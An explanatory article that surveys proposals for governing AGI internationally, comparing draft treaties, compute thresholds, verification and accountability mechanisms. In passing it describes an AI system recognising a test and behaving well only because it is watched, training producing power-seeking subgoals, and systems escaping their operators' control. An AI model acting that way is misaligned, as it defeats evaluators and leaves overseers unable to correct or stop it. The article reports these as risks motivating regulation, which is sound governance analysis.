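# Safety and accountability in proposals for the international governance of AGI

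## What are the proposals for governing AGI internationally, and what do safety and accountability mean in them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each said they are trying to build one. Since 2023, lawyers, political scientists, research institutes and campaigners have proposed ways for states to govern that attempt together, from a treaty that would forbid it to an international organisation that would take it over. In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which states jointly govern some matter. Under most of the proposals, a regime for AGI should both prevent a catastrophe and make those who hold power over AI answer for what they do with it. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023),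 one of the first law articles on the subject, calls these objectives safety and accountability.

In this literature, safety has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech and concerns only catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Llerena acknowledges that AI also causes lesser harms but leaves them out.

### Why unsolved alignment changes the task

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or operators intend. Nobody knows how to do this for advanced systems because of how they are built. A modern AI system is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each of which has a number. An optimisation procedure, rather than the developers, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs are roughly what the developers want. The resulting system works, but the developers cannot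 trace how any one number contributes to a given answer. Llerena calls this by its common name, the "black box problem".

An aviation authority can license an aircraft because engineers know why it flies and can calculate the load at which a wing will break. An AI inspector, by contrast, can test a system and observe what it does. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that building systems that act as intended in novel circumstances is a hard problem and may get harder. Tests cannot include truly novel circumstances. A failed test gives the inspector grounds to stop the system, but a pass proves much less about whether the system is safe.

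Medicines regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, on the strength of trials alone. Trials could be less reliable for AGI, because a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well for that reason, which a drug cannot do. Regulators can also withdraw a bad drug after it harms some patients, but they may have no chance to withdraw an AGI. While no test shows that a system is safe, a regime cannot simply license "safe" AGI and has to decide what to permit without knowing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits to capability and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but doubts that companies will keep to it unless the agreement is global, because voluntary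 limits give an advantage to those that ignore them.

Unsolved alignment matters mainly for loss of control, in which a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. In misuse, the system follows the orders of someone who wants to cause harm, for instance with a chemical weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Solving alignment would not prevent misuse and might make it worse, since a terrorist would also prefer a system that reliably does what its operator intends. *Treaty-Following AI* accordingly lists malicious misuse and agents that act beyond their principals' control as separate reasons for new agreements between states.

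The difference also affects how much states' interests overlap. Llerena argues that if an AGI might escape everyone's control, it does not matter which state or company builds it first, and every state has an interest in preventing that loss of control. Misuse creates no such shared interest, because a government that fears what a rival would do with AGI has a reason to want its own first.

### Compute and weights

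The term "AGI" is a poor basis for a prohibition because people use it in different senses and there is no agreed test for when a system qualifies. Drafters have therefore applied most of their rules to compute and model weights, which inspectors can count or lock up.

Compute is short for computing power, and in a treaty it usually means the total number of calculations used to train a model. According to Llerena, training a large model begins with months of processing enormous quantities of text on thousands of specialised chips with fast links between them. Further rounds of training, or fine-tuning, then make the raw model useful. The same work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips, by an estimate that Llerena cites. American and allied companies design nearly all of the suitable chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, dominates production of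 the advanced ones. Because training depends on specialised hardware from so few suppliers, regulators can track the chips. This is the basis for compute thresholds, which set a number of calculations in training (say 10^25, or ten trillion trillion) above which a developer needs a licence or may not train the model at all.

A compute threshold is limited because it measures the computation used to train a model, while people worry about what the model can do. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of calculations needed. But better algorithms reduce that number, so models as capable as those the threshold was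 meant to cover will eventually fall below it unless regulators keep lowering it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without months of training or a licence, though running it on a large scale still takes chips. A thief can also fine-tune the copy, changing its weights to try to remove the developer's restraints. A compute threshold governs the training of a model and offers no protection once the weights have leaked, so proposals that limit compute usually need rules on weight security as well.

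### Treaty, agency, joint project

Under the treaty model, states agree to binding limits on AI development and check one another's compliance. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer it as an illustration.

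Under the agency model, a standing international body sets standards, inspects or certifies, while companies and governments keep developing AI. Ho and colleagues describe one such body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, and compare it with the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under the joint-project, or consortium, model, several states develop AGI together in one organisation, and in some versions no one else is allowed to develop it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it along with other such schemes.

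Real proposals mix these types. Miotti co-wrote both the MAGIC paper and a treaty proposal, and in September 2026 he called for an outright ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Ho and colleagues split governance into eight functions, including setting standards, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs such as chips, and building frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and stress that institutions could divide these up in many ways. Some ideas fit none of the types. For example, *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could act without the leading states by making access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards.

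Much depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep to an agreement. The treaty model needs it most, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing has little reason to hold back. Ho and colleagues expected in 2023 that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, though they thought the great powers might still share an interest in safety. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

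As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on the development of frontier AI is in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest in form. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October but only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and even then its conference of the parties would have no power to impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what anyone may train. The EU's AI Act does bind developers, with heavy fines, but Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes its duties on general-purpose models as conditions for operating in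 the European market. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a related subject, ended in November without a commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed the same month that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement from their talks includes this agreement.

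### What it means to hold someone to account

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as one party's right to hold another to certain standards, judge whether it has met them, and impose sanctions if it has not. Both the standards and the parties' authority must also be generally recognized as legitimate. This definition is stricter than common usage, in which "accountability" can mean almost any restraint on power.

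Bombing a rival state's data centre may restrain the rival, but it does not hold the rival to account in this sense. Checks and balances don't count as accountability either, because they require several actors to agree before anything happens. In Grant and Keohane's example, the American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a mechanism of accountability. By the same reasoning, requiring a licence to start a large training run is a check, and fining someone who starts one without a licence is accountability.

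Accountability could hardly make AGI safe on its own, because it operates after the fact, and the worst outcomes might leave nobody to impose a sanction. It can still help in advance, since people who expect punishment behave differently, and smaller breaches can be punished before a disaster happens.

Grant and Keohane find two views in political thought about who has the right to judge those in power. On the delegation view, it is the people who entrusted them with power, and on the participation view, it is the people their power affects. Within a democracy, an election satisfies both. Internationally, the two views can conflict. The World Bank can answer to the governments that fund it or to the poor people who live with its projects, and these groups want different things. It is also hard to decide who counts as affected, since the participation view would entitle everyone who buys petrol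 to a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. With AGI that uncertainty disappears because everyone is affected, but there is still no world electorate through which everyone could act.

In practice Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms at work in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who holds whom to account | Cost to the power-holder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation, their subordinates | Career prospects | Authority of the UN Secretary-General |
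| Supervisory | States, an international organisation and its head | Less freedom to act, loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
| Fiscal | Funders, the body they fund | Budget cuts | States withholding UN dues |
| Legal | Courts, officials and agencies | Anything from reduced authority to criminal penalties | International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers, firms and governments | Dearer capital, or none | Capital markets refusing to lend to developing countries in a crisis |
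| Peer | Organisations, their counterparts | Loss of others' cooperation | A marine certification body checking Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the general public, an individual or agency | Prestige | Damage to American "soft power" from acting alone |

An AGI regime has to apply such mechanisms both to those it governs and to itself. Accountability of the governed means that states and developers must report to the regime, be judged by its rules and bear the consequences. Accountability of the regime means that its own officials and bodies must answer to states and the public. If an inspector finds that a laboratory never declared a large training run, and the regime withdraws the laboratory's licence, the regime has held the laboratory accountable. But the inspector might have misread the records or passed the laboratory's secrets to her own government.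 She can be held accountable only if the treaty creates a body that can hear the laboratory's complaint and dismiss her.

Grant and Keohane reject the view, often held by critics, that this gap is normal in international organisations. They rank such organisations among the most accountable actors in world politics, because states sit on their boards and fund them. But they object that these organisations answer mainly to powerful states and hardly to the public. They also find that only peers and concern for reputation consistently hold powerful states to account, with the World Trade Organization as the main exception. If both findings carry over to AGI, the regime would answer mainly to the United States and China, which would also be the hardest governments for it to hold to account.

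## What should a global regime aim at while nobody can reliably align advanced AI?

Llerena's proposal for an AGI regime starts from a well-known risk. He derives an objective from it, then chooses mechanisms (the duties and procedures that would achieve the objective) and legal bodies to run them. The regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black describe the opposite route, in which regulators start from what they want to protect and then list the threats to it. They concede that this route involves many value-laden decisions. Llerena hopes to leave less to discretion by starting from risks that researchers have already studied.

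The method leaves drafters plenty of discretion because they still have to choose the risks. Llerena chooses misalignment and misuse, and admits that the framing of risks is subjective and depends heavily on policy preferences. A drafter who worried most about one country dominating the rest could follow the same steps and end up with different objectives. The method is more useful for checking a finished design, because anyone can ask which danger each mechanism is meant to reduce.

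The paper is an early and orderly attempt to connect dangers with remedies, but it has little authority of its own, so its proposals depend on the arguments for them. Llerena wrote it in September 2023 as a summer fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Several citations are unfinished, and one footnote is only a reminder to find a source on what GPT-3 could do. Llerena also says that he did not explore the political obstacles to such a regime.

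### From misalignment to safety

In Llerena's account, training can produce a misaligned system in two ways. Developers may train the system to score well on a measure that also rewards behaviour they don't want. Even if the measure is sound, the system may develop subgoals. Gathering resources, information or power helps with many tasks, so a system that had learned to seek power could score well throughout its training.

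He responds by making safety his objective. One way to pursue it is red teaming, in which outside testers look for dangerous behaviour before a model is released. He cites a survey in which 98% of experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society agreed at least somewhat that companies should commission such tests for powerful models. The regime would set minimum standards for the testers' experience, resources and access to the model, and have them report certain results to regulators.

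Llerena also wants states to license high-risk models, both at certain stages of training and before release, with the burden of proof on the developer. Since nobody can prove that an advanced model is safe, the licensing office would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a ban. To grant any licences, the office would have to accept less than proof, such as evidence that the model passed certain tests or stayed below a certain level of capability.

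Developers would keep some duties after release, because a model can become more dangerous once people start using it. Users can fine-tune it, connect it to outside tools or find prompts that draw better reasoning out of it. Llerena would have developers repeat their risk assessments, report incidents and keep the means to withdraw a model quickly. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but as he notes elsewhere, software that has reached the general public is hard to recall.

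### From misuse to accountability

Llerena's leading example of misuse is bioterrorism. By an estimate he cites, between 30,000 and 120,000 experts could create known pathogens, and a capable enough model could extend this ability to anyone with access to it. He also describes an experiment in which researchers at a pharmaceutical company rewarded an AI for proposing toxic molecules, which they normally penalised. According to Llerena, it produced molecules more toxic than known chemical warfare agents, although its training data included none of those agents.

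A regime can hardly prevent such misuse by pursuing users, because they may be anonymous and may already have a copy of the model. Developers are easier to find because they need specialised chips. Llerena therefore directs the regime at developers and the states where they operate. He defines his objective here, accountability, by four kinds of mechanism. Transparency mechanisms require states to share information with one another or with an international body. Oversight mechanisms actively monitor the regulated technology and states' compliance. Complaint mechanisms allow a body to hear and decide grievances against a country. Enforcement mechanisms allow a court or other authority to sanction a state that fails to control private entities under its jurisdiction.

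Enforcement depends on the other mechanisms, since no authority can punish a training run it doesn't know about. Together, the mechanisms meet most of Grant and Keohane's requirements for accountability: reports and inspections show whether a state has met a standard, someone rules on the complaint, and a sanction can follow. But while they make states and developers answer to the regime, nothing in the definition makes the regime's own officials answer to anyone. Llerena does let states appeal when the regime assigns a model or chip to a risk class, but he treats this as part of the safety procedure.

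The risks he describes also match his objectives less neatly than they appear to. He counts the reckless release of an unaligned AI as misuse, though the danger is loss of control. Red teams can test whether a model will help with bioweapons as well as look for signs of power-seeking. A licensing system achieves little unless somebody detects and punishes unlicensed training. A regime would therefore need both sets of mechanisms against either risk.

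### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulators often estimate a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its size. With misaligned AGI, they have no past cases for estimating the likelihood. Llerena therefore turns to precaution, and especially to the work of Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who has applied the idea mainly to environmental problems such as climate change.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Llerena expects little controversy over applying this to AGI but concedes that it gives little guidance on what to do. A much stronger version requires regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Since almost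 anything carries a possible risk, this version needs some threshold of scientific plausibility.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed a more specific rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of an investor who buys land with gold in it although mining would cost too much today. Owning the land lets the investor mine if the cost falls. Sunstein describes the general attitude as "act, then learn" rather than "wait and learn". For AGI, acting would mean restricting development now, and waiting would mean letting it continue until the danger is clearer. As Llerena applies the rule, humanity gets the option by holding off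 AGI until someone solves alignment, and accepting the suffering that AGI might have relieved in the meantime.

A simple model shows when delaying AGI is better than building it today. Suppose that AGI built today would cause a catastrophe with a loss L with probability p, and would otherwise bring a benefit B. The expected value of building it is (1 − p)B − pL. Now suppose that states delay, which reduces the expected value by c, and that with probability q researchers use the time to learn how to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, so that developers build only safe ones. If the research fails, someone builds AGI anyway. The expected value of delay is then (1 − p)B − (1 − q)pL − c, which is higher than that of building today whenever qpL is greater than c.

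Llerena cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. If we use that estimate and assume alignment research has a 50% chance of success, delay is worth up to 5% of the loss. When the loss is human extinction, that justifies giving up a great deal to delay.

But if researchers learn nothing during the delay, q is zero and states gain nothing from waiting. Some of what researchers learn may also bring the danger closer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures may advance AI capabilities or require advanced capabilities in the first place. And a developer outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe before the research is finished. The option is therefore worth little unless all capable developers hold back together. They are unlikely to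 do so without verification, so precaution already depends on accountability of the governed.

Delay also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein grants that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. If a company drills for oil five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. If AGI is delayed, people might die of diseases that it would have helped to cure. But people can still choose to build AGI after a ten-year delay, whereas extinction ends all choices. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban keeps no option open in Sunstein's sense, because nobody could ever decide to build AGI later. A treaty that follows his logic should set the conditions under which development may resume.

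Llerena also considers maximin, a rule for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of developing AGI is human extinction, and Llerena thinks the worst outcome of a ban is probably better than that. But as he states the rule, it applies when the options have the same best outcome, and he simply assumes that they do. This seems doubtful, since he begins by calling the possible benefits of AGI "almost innumerable". He takes two further conditions from Sunstein, that the gap between the worst outcomes must be very large and that following the rule must not lead to excessive losses. He considers high losses unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the medical research he expects AGI to drive.

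A ban might also end in extinction if somebody secretly broke it and built a misaligned AGI. On a strict reading of maximin, the ban and free development would then be tied. Preferring the ban requires claiming that extinction is less likely under it, which is already an estimate of probability.

The stronger arguments for precaution all face the difficulty of needing probabilities. Plausibility thresholds are rough judgements of probability, and the value of an option depends on p and q. Llerena accepts this and concludes that regulators must assign probabilities whichever framework they use. A rough range may be enough, though. Someone who puts p at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support a delay if its burden is small enough to make it worthwhile at 2%. They will still disagree about more burdensome measures, and no precautionary principle can settle that disagreement. If L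 is large enough, almost any p also seems to justify almost any measure. Sunstein limits maximin here by excluding cases in which the worst outcome is highly improbable and the alternative is both much better and much more likely.

Llerena suggests narrowing the estimate by having regulators assume that any highly capable system is misaligned to some extent. They would then mainly have to predict how capable a planned model will be. They could do this from its compute, chip quality and training time, and add a margin of safety.

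There is also a political reason for precaution. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may delay a measure without good reason when its costs fall now and its benefits lie in the distant future. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, argues that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about should first have very strong evidence. He would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than risk everyone's death or the loss of democracy.

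### Other objectives for a regime

The strictest objective is to prevent superintelligence at least until someone can make it safe. In principle, a regime could do this without any progress on alignment. Bengio observes that if humanity coordinated perfectly, it could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI, but he adds that the competing interests of billions of people are currently driving a race. A more modest aim is to buy time, which Llerena presents as the least that his safety measures could achieve. In 2023 he thought it extremely unlikely that the United States and the other necessary countries would completely ban developing models that might become AGI.

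Other objectives concern AI's benefits. Ho and colleagues want international institutions to spread beneficial technology and harmonise regulation, as well as ensure safe development and manage geopolitical risks. Harmonisation is partly meant to sustain innovation, because developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. Llerena also tries to protect innovation by sparing minor applications of AI, and he warns that licensing could entrench leading companies.

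These aims can conflict. A model that helps poor countries with drug research might also help someone make a weapon, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this risk could limit how widely an institution distributes AI. Blomquist and colleagues worry that safety requirements could unduly restrict the use of AI against poverty. They also explain that the market provides too little safety because a company pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits, including competitors who spend nothing.

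| Source | Main aims or concerns | Place of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Llerena | Safety, accountability | One of two objectives, applied to states and developers |
| Ho and colleagues | Spreading benefits, harmonising regulation, safe development and use, managing geopolitical risk | Not an objective, though monitoring compliance is a function |
| Blomquist and colleagues | Safety as a benefit for all, fairness to developing countries | Shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states |
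| Bengio | Control of AGI, prevention of abuse | Needed so that no person, company or government can abuse AGI's power |

Ho and colleagues do not include accountability among their four objectives, but they treat holding states and companies to the rules as a means to other ends. They judge that monitoring compliance would help manage geopolitical risk and might help make development safe. None of their eight functions is to supervise the international institutions themselves. Preventing superintelligence has a similar gap if it is the only aim, because a regime could achieve it without being accountable to anyone.

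### How accountability relates to safety

Accountability may be valuable simply as a means to safety. Llerena often reasons this way, for example when he argues that reports on training runs would let national authorities hold companies responsible for breaking the rules. The argument is strong while alignment remains unsolved, because regulators who cannot rely on tests depend on what developers tell them, and developers have more reason to tell the truth if they can lose their licence for lying. But anyone who values accountability only for this reason should be ready to give it up wherever secrecy or quick action would prevent more harm.

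Bengio gives a reason for accountability that would still apply if alignment were solved. A government whose AGI followed its orders exactly could use it to oppress its own people or dominate other countries. Bengio argues that even if people knew how to control a superintelligence, they would lack the political institutions to prevent such abuse. On this view, accountability is a separate protection from alignment, and it has to cover governments and any international body that holds an AGI. Llerena's account of misuse is too narrow to address abuse by governments, because his examples are mostly of terrorists and reckless individuals. States appear in his enforcement scheme chiefly as authorities that have failed to control private companies.

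Accountability can also make the regime less safe. Llerena imagines the regime learning of a model that can design bioweapons. He would have its officials tell only those who need to know, such as the developer, the state of origin and possibly the states at risk. If officials published the finding, outsiders could judge how well they had handled it, but a terrorist would also learn which model to look for. Hearings and appeals take time, and someone could copy a dangerous model before they end.

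The case for holding developers accountable rests mainly on safety, while the case for holding the regime's own officials accountable rests more on preventing abuse. Safety and accountability can conflict over secrecy, speed, voting rights and the concentration of power. These conflicts are probably hardest to avoid with the officials, who would hold the most dangerous information and make the most urgent decisions.

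## How would a treaty limiting AI development work, and who would answer to whom under it?

To keep the most dangerous AI systems from being built, states would need rules that apply to particular chips, laboratories and people. Three drafts from outside government differ widely in the rules they propose and in how they would treat the people who have to follow them.

### A halt led by the United States and China

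The longest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It calls on states to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft's fifteen articles restrict the steps towards building one. The regime would presume that any unauthorised training beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for.

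States would ban all training runs above 10^24 calculations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit its code and open its data to supervised inspection. Training could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had checked that the code used only techniques on an approved list and had approved the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 calculations. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for work they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

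Developers could evade these limits by hiding their chips, so states would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are common AI chips from the American company Nvidia, and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the place of use, and would use cameras, power measurements and similar methods to check what the declared chips were being used for.

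States would also prohibit or closely monitor research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. It would appoint and could dismiss the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, approve training techniques and classify research. The council could act only if both members agreed, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

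### A compute cap and a conditional treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter text, which later authors credit jointly to Miotti and Akash Wasil. Above 10^21 calculations, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security. Above 10^24, states would prohibit development, possession and use. Taken literally, this would outlaw many existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above that level by mid-2025. They leave such models in use because developers have published the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies.

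The 2023 treaty also bans AGI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they take. So Miotti was returning to an old demand in September 2026 when he urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Under the 2023 text, an international agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely. A precautionary delay needs this kind of condition for resuming development. Scher and colleagues also discuss conditions, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, but don't include them in the articles.

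Miotti's treaty only commits the parties to negotiate about creating his proposed agency. *Taking control* (2023), his companion paper with Wasil, proposes that the MAGIC consortium enforce a global cap.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty that would not ban any level of training in advance. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would set a compute threshold and revise it. They or other public bodies would repeatedly audit any model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below set levels. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable,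 the state would have to ensure that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues leave it unclear what would happen after an inconclusive audit. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If developers bore it while alignment remains unsolved, the treaty would be almost a ban, like Llerena's licensing scheme. If the institutes bore it, most models above the threshold would probably go ahead.

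### One training run under the three treaties

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the run takes

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^24 calculations.

The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 H100 prices. The cluster would need less than three months to perform the 3 × 10^24 calculations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025.

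The run would pass Miotti's lower threshold after 42 minutes, and the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval after about seven hours. On the 29th day it would reach 10^24, where both treaties impose a ban. The MIRI draft would prevent the run from starting, because the developer has to declare the planned total beforehand. Miotti's definition has a loophole because it counts only 32-bit calculations, and developers commonly train at lower precision. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would choose the threshold. If they adopted the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, the developer could run these chips for more than nine months before any audit.

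Better algorithms would soon undermine any of these thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 calculations would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. A few months later it would fall below 10^22, where the MIRI draft requires no report, and someone could train it on 16 undeclared H100s in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own.

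A regime could respond by dividing its thresholds by three every year, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Miotti's proposal uses this method and does not restrict research. A conference in Geneva would review the thresholds at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research so that the thresholds could stay fixed. Even without such restrictions, progress might slow if researchers could no longer test ideas in large runs, but negotiators could hardly count on that.

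All these limits concern training. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that people could use existing models to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Once models can do that, inspectors also have to check what people use them for. The drafters warn that this monitoring gets harder as models improve and might become impossible.

### Who may accuse, judge and leave

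| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may accuse | Any party | Any party, by reporting suspects to the UN Security Council | Left open |
| Who judges | The United States and China, by consensus | Nobody until states create an agency; parties negotiate | Safety institutes judge models; nobody judges states |
| Who may withdraw | Any party, with 12 months' notice and the loss of its large chip clusters | Any party, with six months' notice | Left open |
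| Developers | Need approval for medium-sized runs; no appeal | Must show safeguards and report dangers; no appeal | May have to present a safety case; no appeal |
| Researchers | Can ask what the treaty restricts; protection as whistleblowers | Protection as whistleblowers | No specific rights |
| Citizens | Receive a public explanation when a state uses force | Promise of a share in AI's benefits | Can report harmful incidents |

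Under the MIRI draft, if China suspected an American company of hiding a large training run, it would notify the United States, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If China was not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and no article requires an accused member to abstain, so the United States could block the inspection and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty. Other states would have no such protection. If the two council members, the United States and China, agreed, they could inspect another state's data centres, demand that it give up chips and call for sanctions.

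The two leading powers would thus hold each other to account mainly through what each could find out and do on its own. Both would have inspectors at declared training sites, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both. If they still failed to settle the matter, the draft would allow "Protective Actions" as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any party could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. That party would have to act proportionately, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ended.

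Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and help to prevent abuse. The rules bring a defensive attack closer to accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, because they supply a standard and a sanction. But they don't supply an independent judge, because the council reviews each action afterwards, and the United States or China could veto an adverse finding about its own action.

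The council would answer to hardly anyone outside it. Its two members could amend the treaty for every party if they both agreed. Other states could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

Miotti gives the United States and China no special position, but his treaty also lacks an independent judge. Parties take suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have vetoes, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty enters into force once any two states have ratified it, so it could take effect without binding any leading developer. A state that withdraws may keep its chips. If it gave notice on 1 January, it could legally finish the 30-day run in the example above by the end of July.

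Under the MIRI draft, a state that left the treaty would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would also remain subject to Protective Actions. Leaving would therefore not give it the right to build superintelligence. The drafters admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest stronger deterrents, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

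Scholefield and colleagues rely on national institutes, but they report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so institutes would need to recognise one another's results. The American institute would then judge American models for the whole world, even if its own government wanted to win an AI race. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might reduce suspicion between states, but they make the inspectors' involvement optional. China also had no official safety institute in 2025, though five Chinese institutions did similar work between them.

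None of the drafts gives developers a right to appeal. A Chinese inspector could refuse to approve an American company's training run because it threatened a Chinese competitor, and the MIRI draft would not require him to give reasons. At most, the company could ask its own government to raise a dispute. Whistleblowers would be much better off under the same draft. States would have to protect them and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop them from reporting a violation.

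### The reach into civil life

Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with materials that few people ever handle, but under the MIRI draft governments would also monitor people for what they know. Nobody could publish, teach or fund prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields or now worked in neighbouring ones, and track their employment. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. The chip limit would also affect any university or hospital with a cluster of more than 16 H100s. Training data that inspectors examine might contain medical records or bank details, although the draft requires access logs and bars inspectors from removing data.

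Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that continued AI research would reduce the computing power needed to build advanced AI, until governments had to monitor everyone's computers or let the treaty fail. Banning research in one narrow field, they argue, would spare the rest of society that monitoring. They also cite precedents such as the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret by default, even when private researchers produce it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have tested it. Still, the Act is some evidence that a democracy could make such a rule again.

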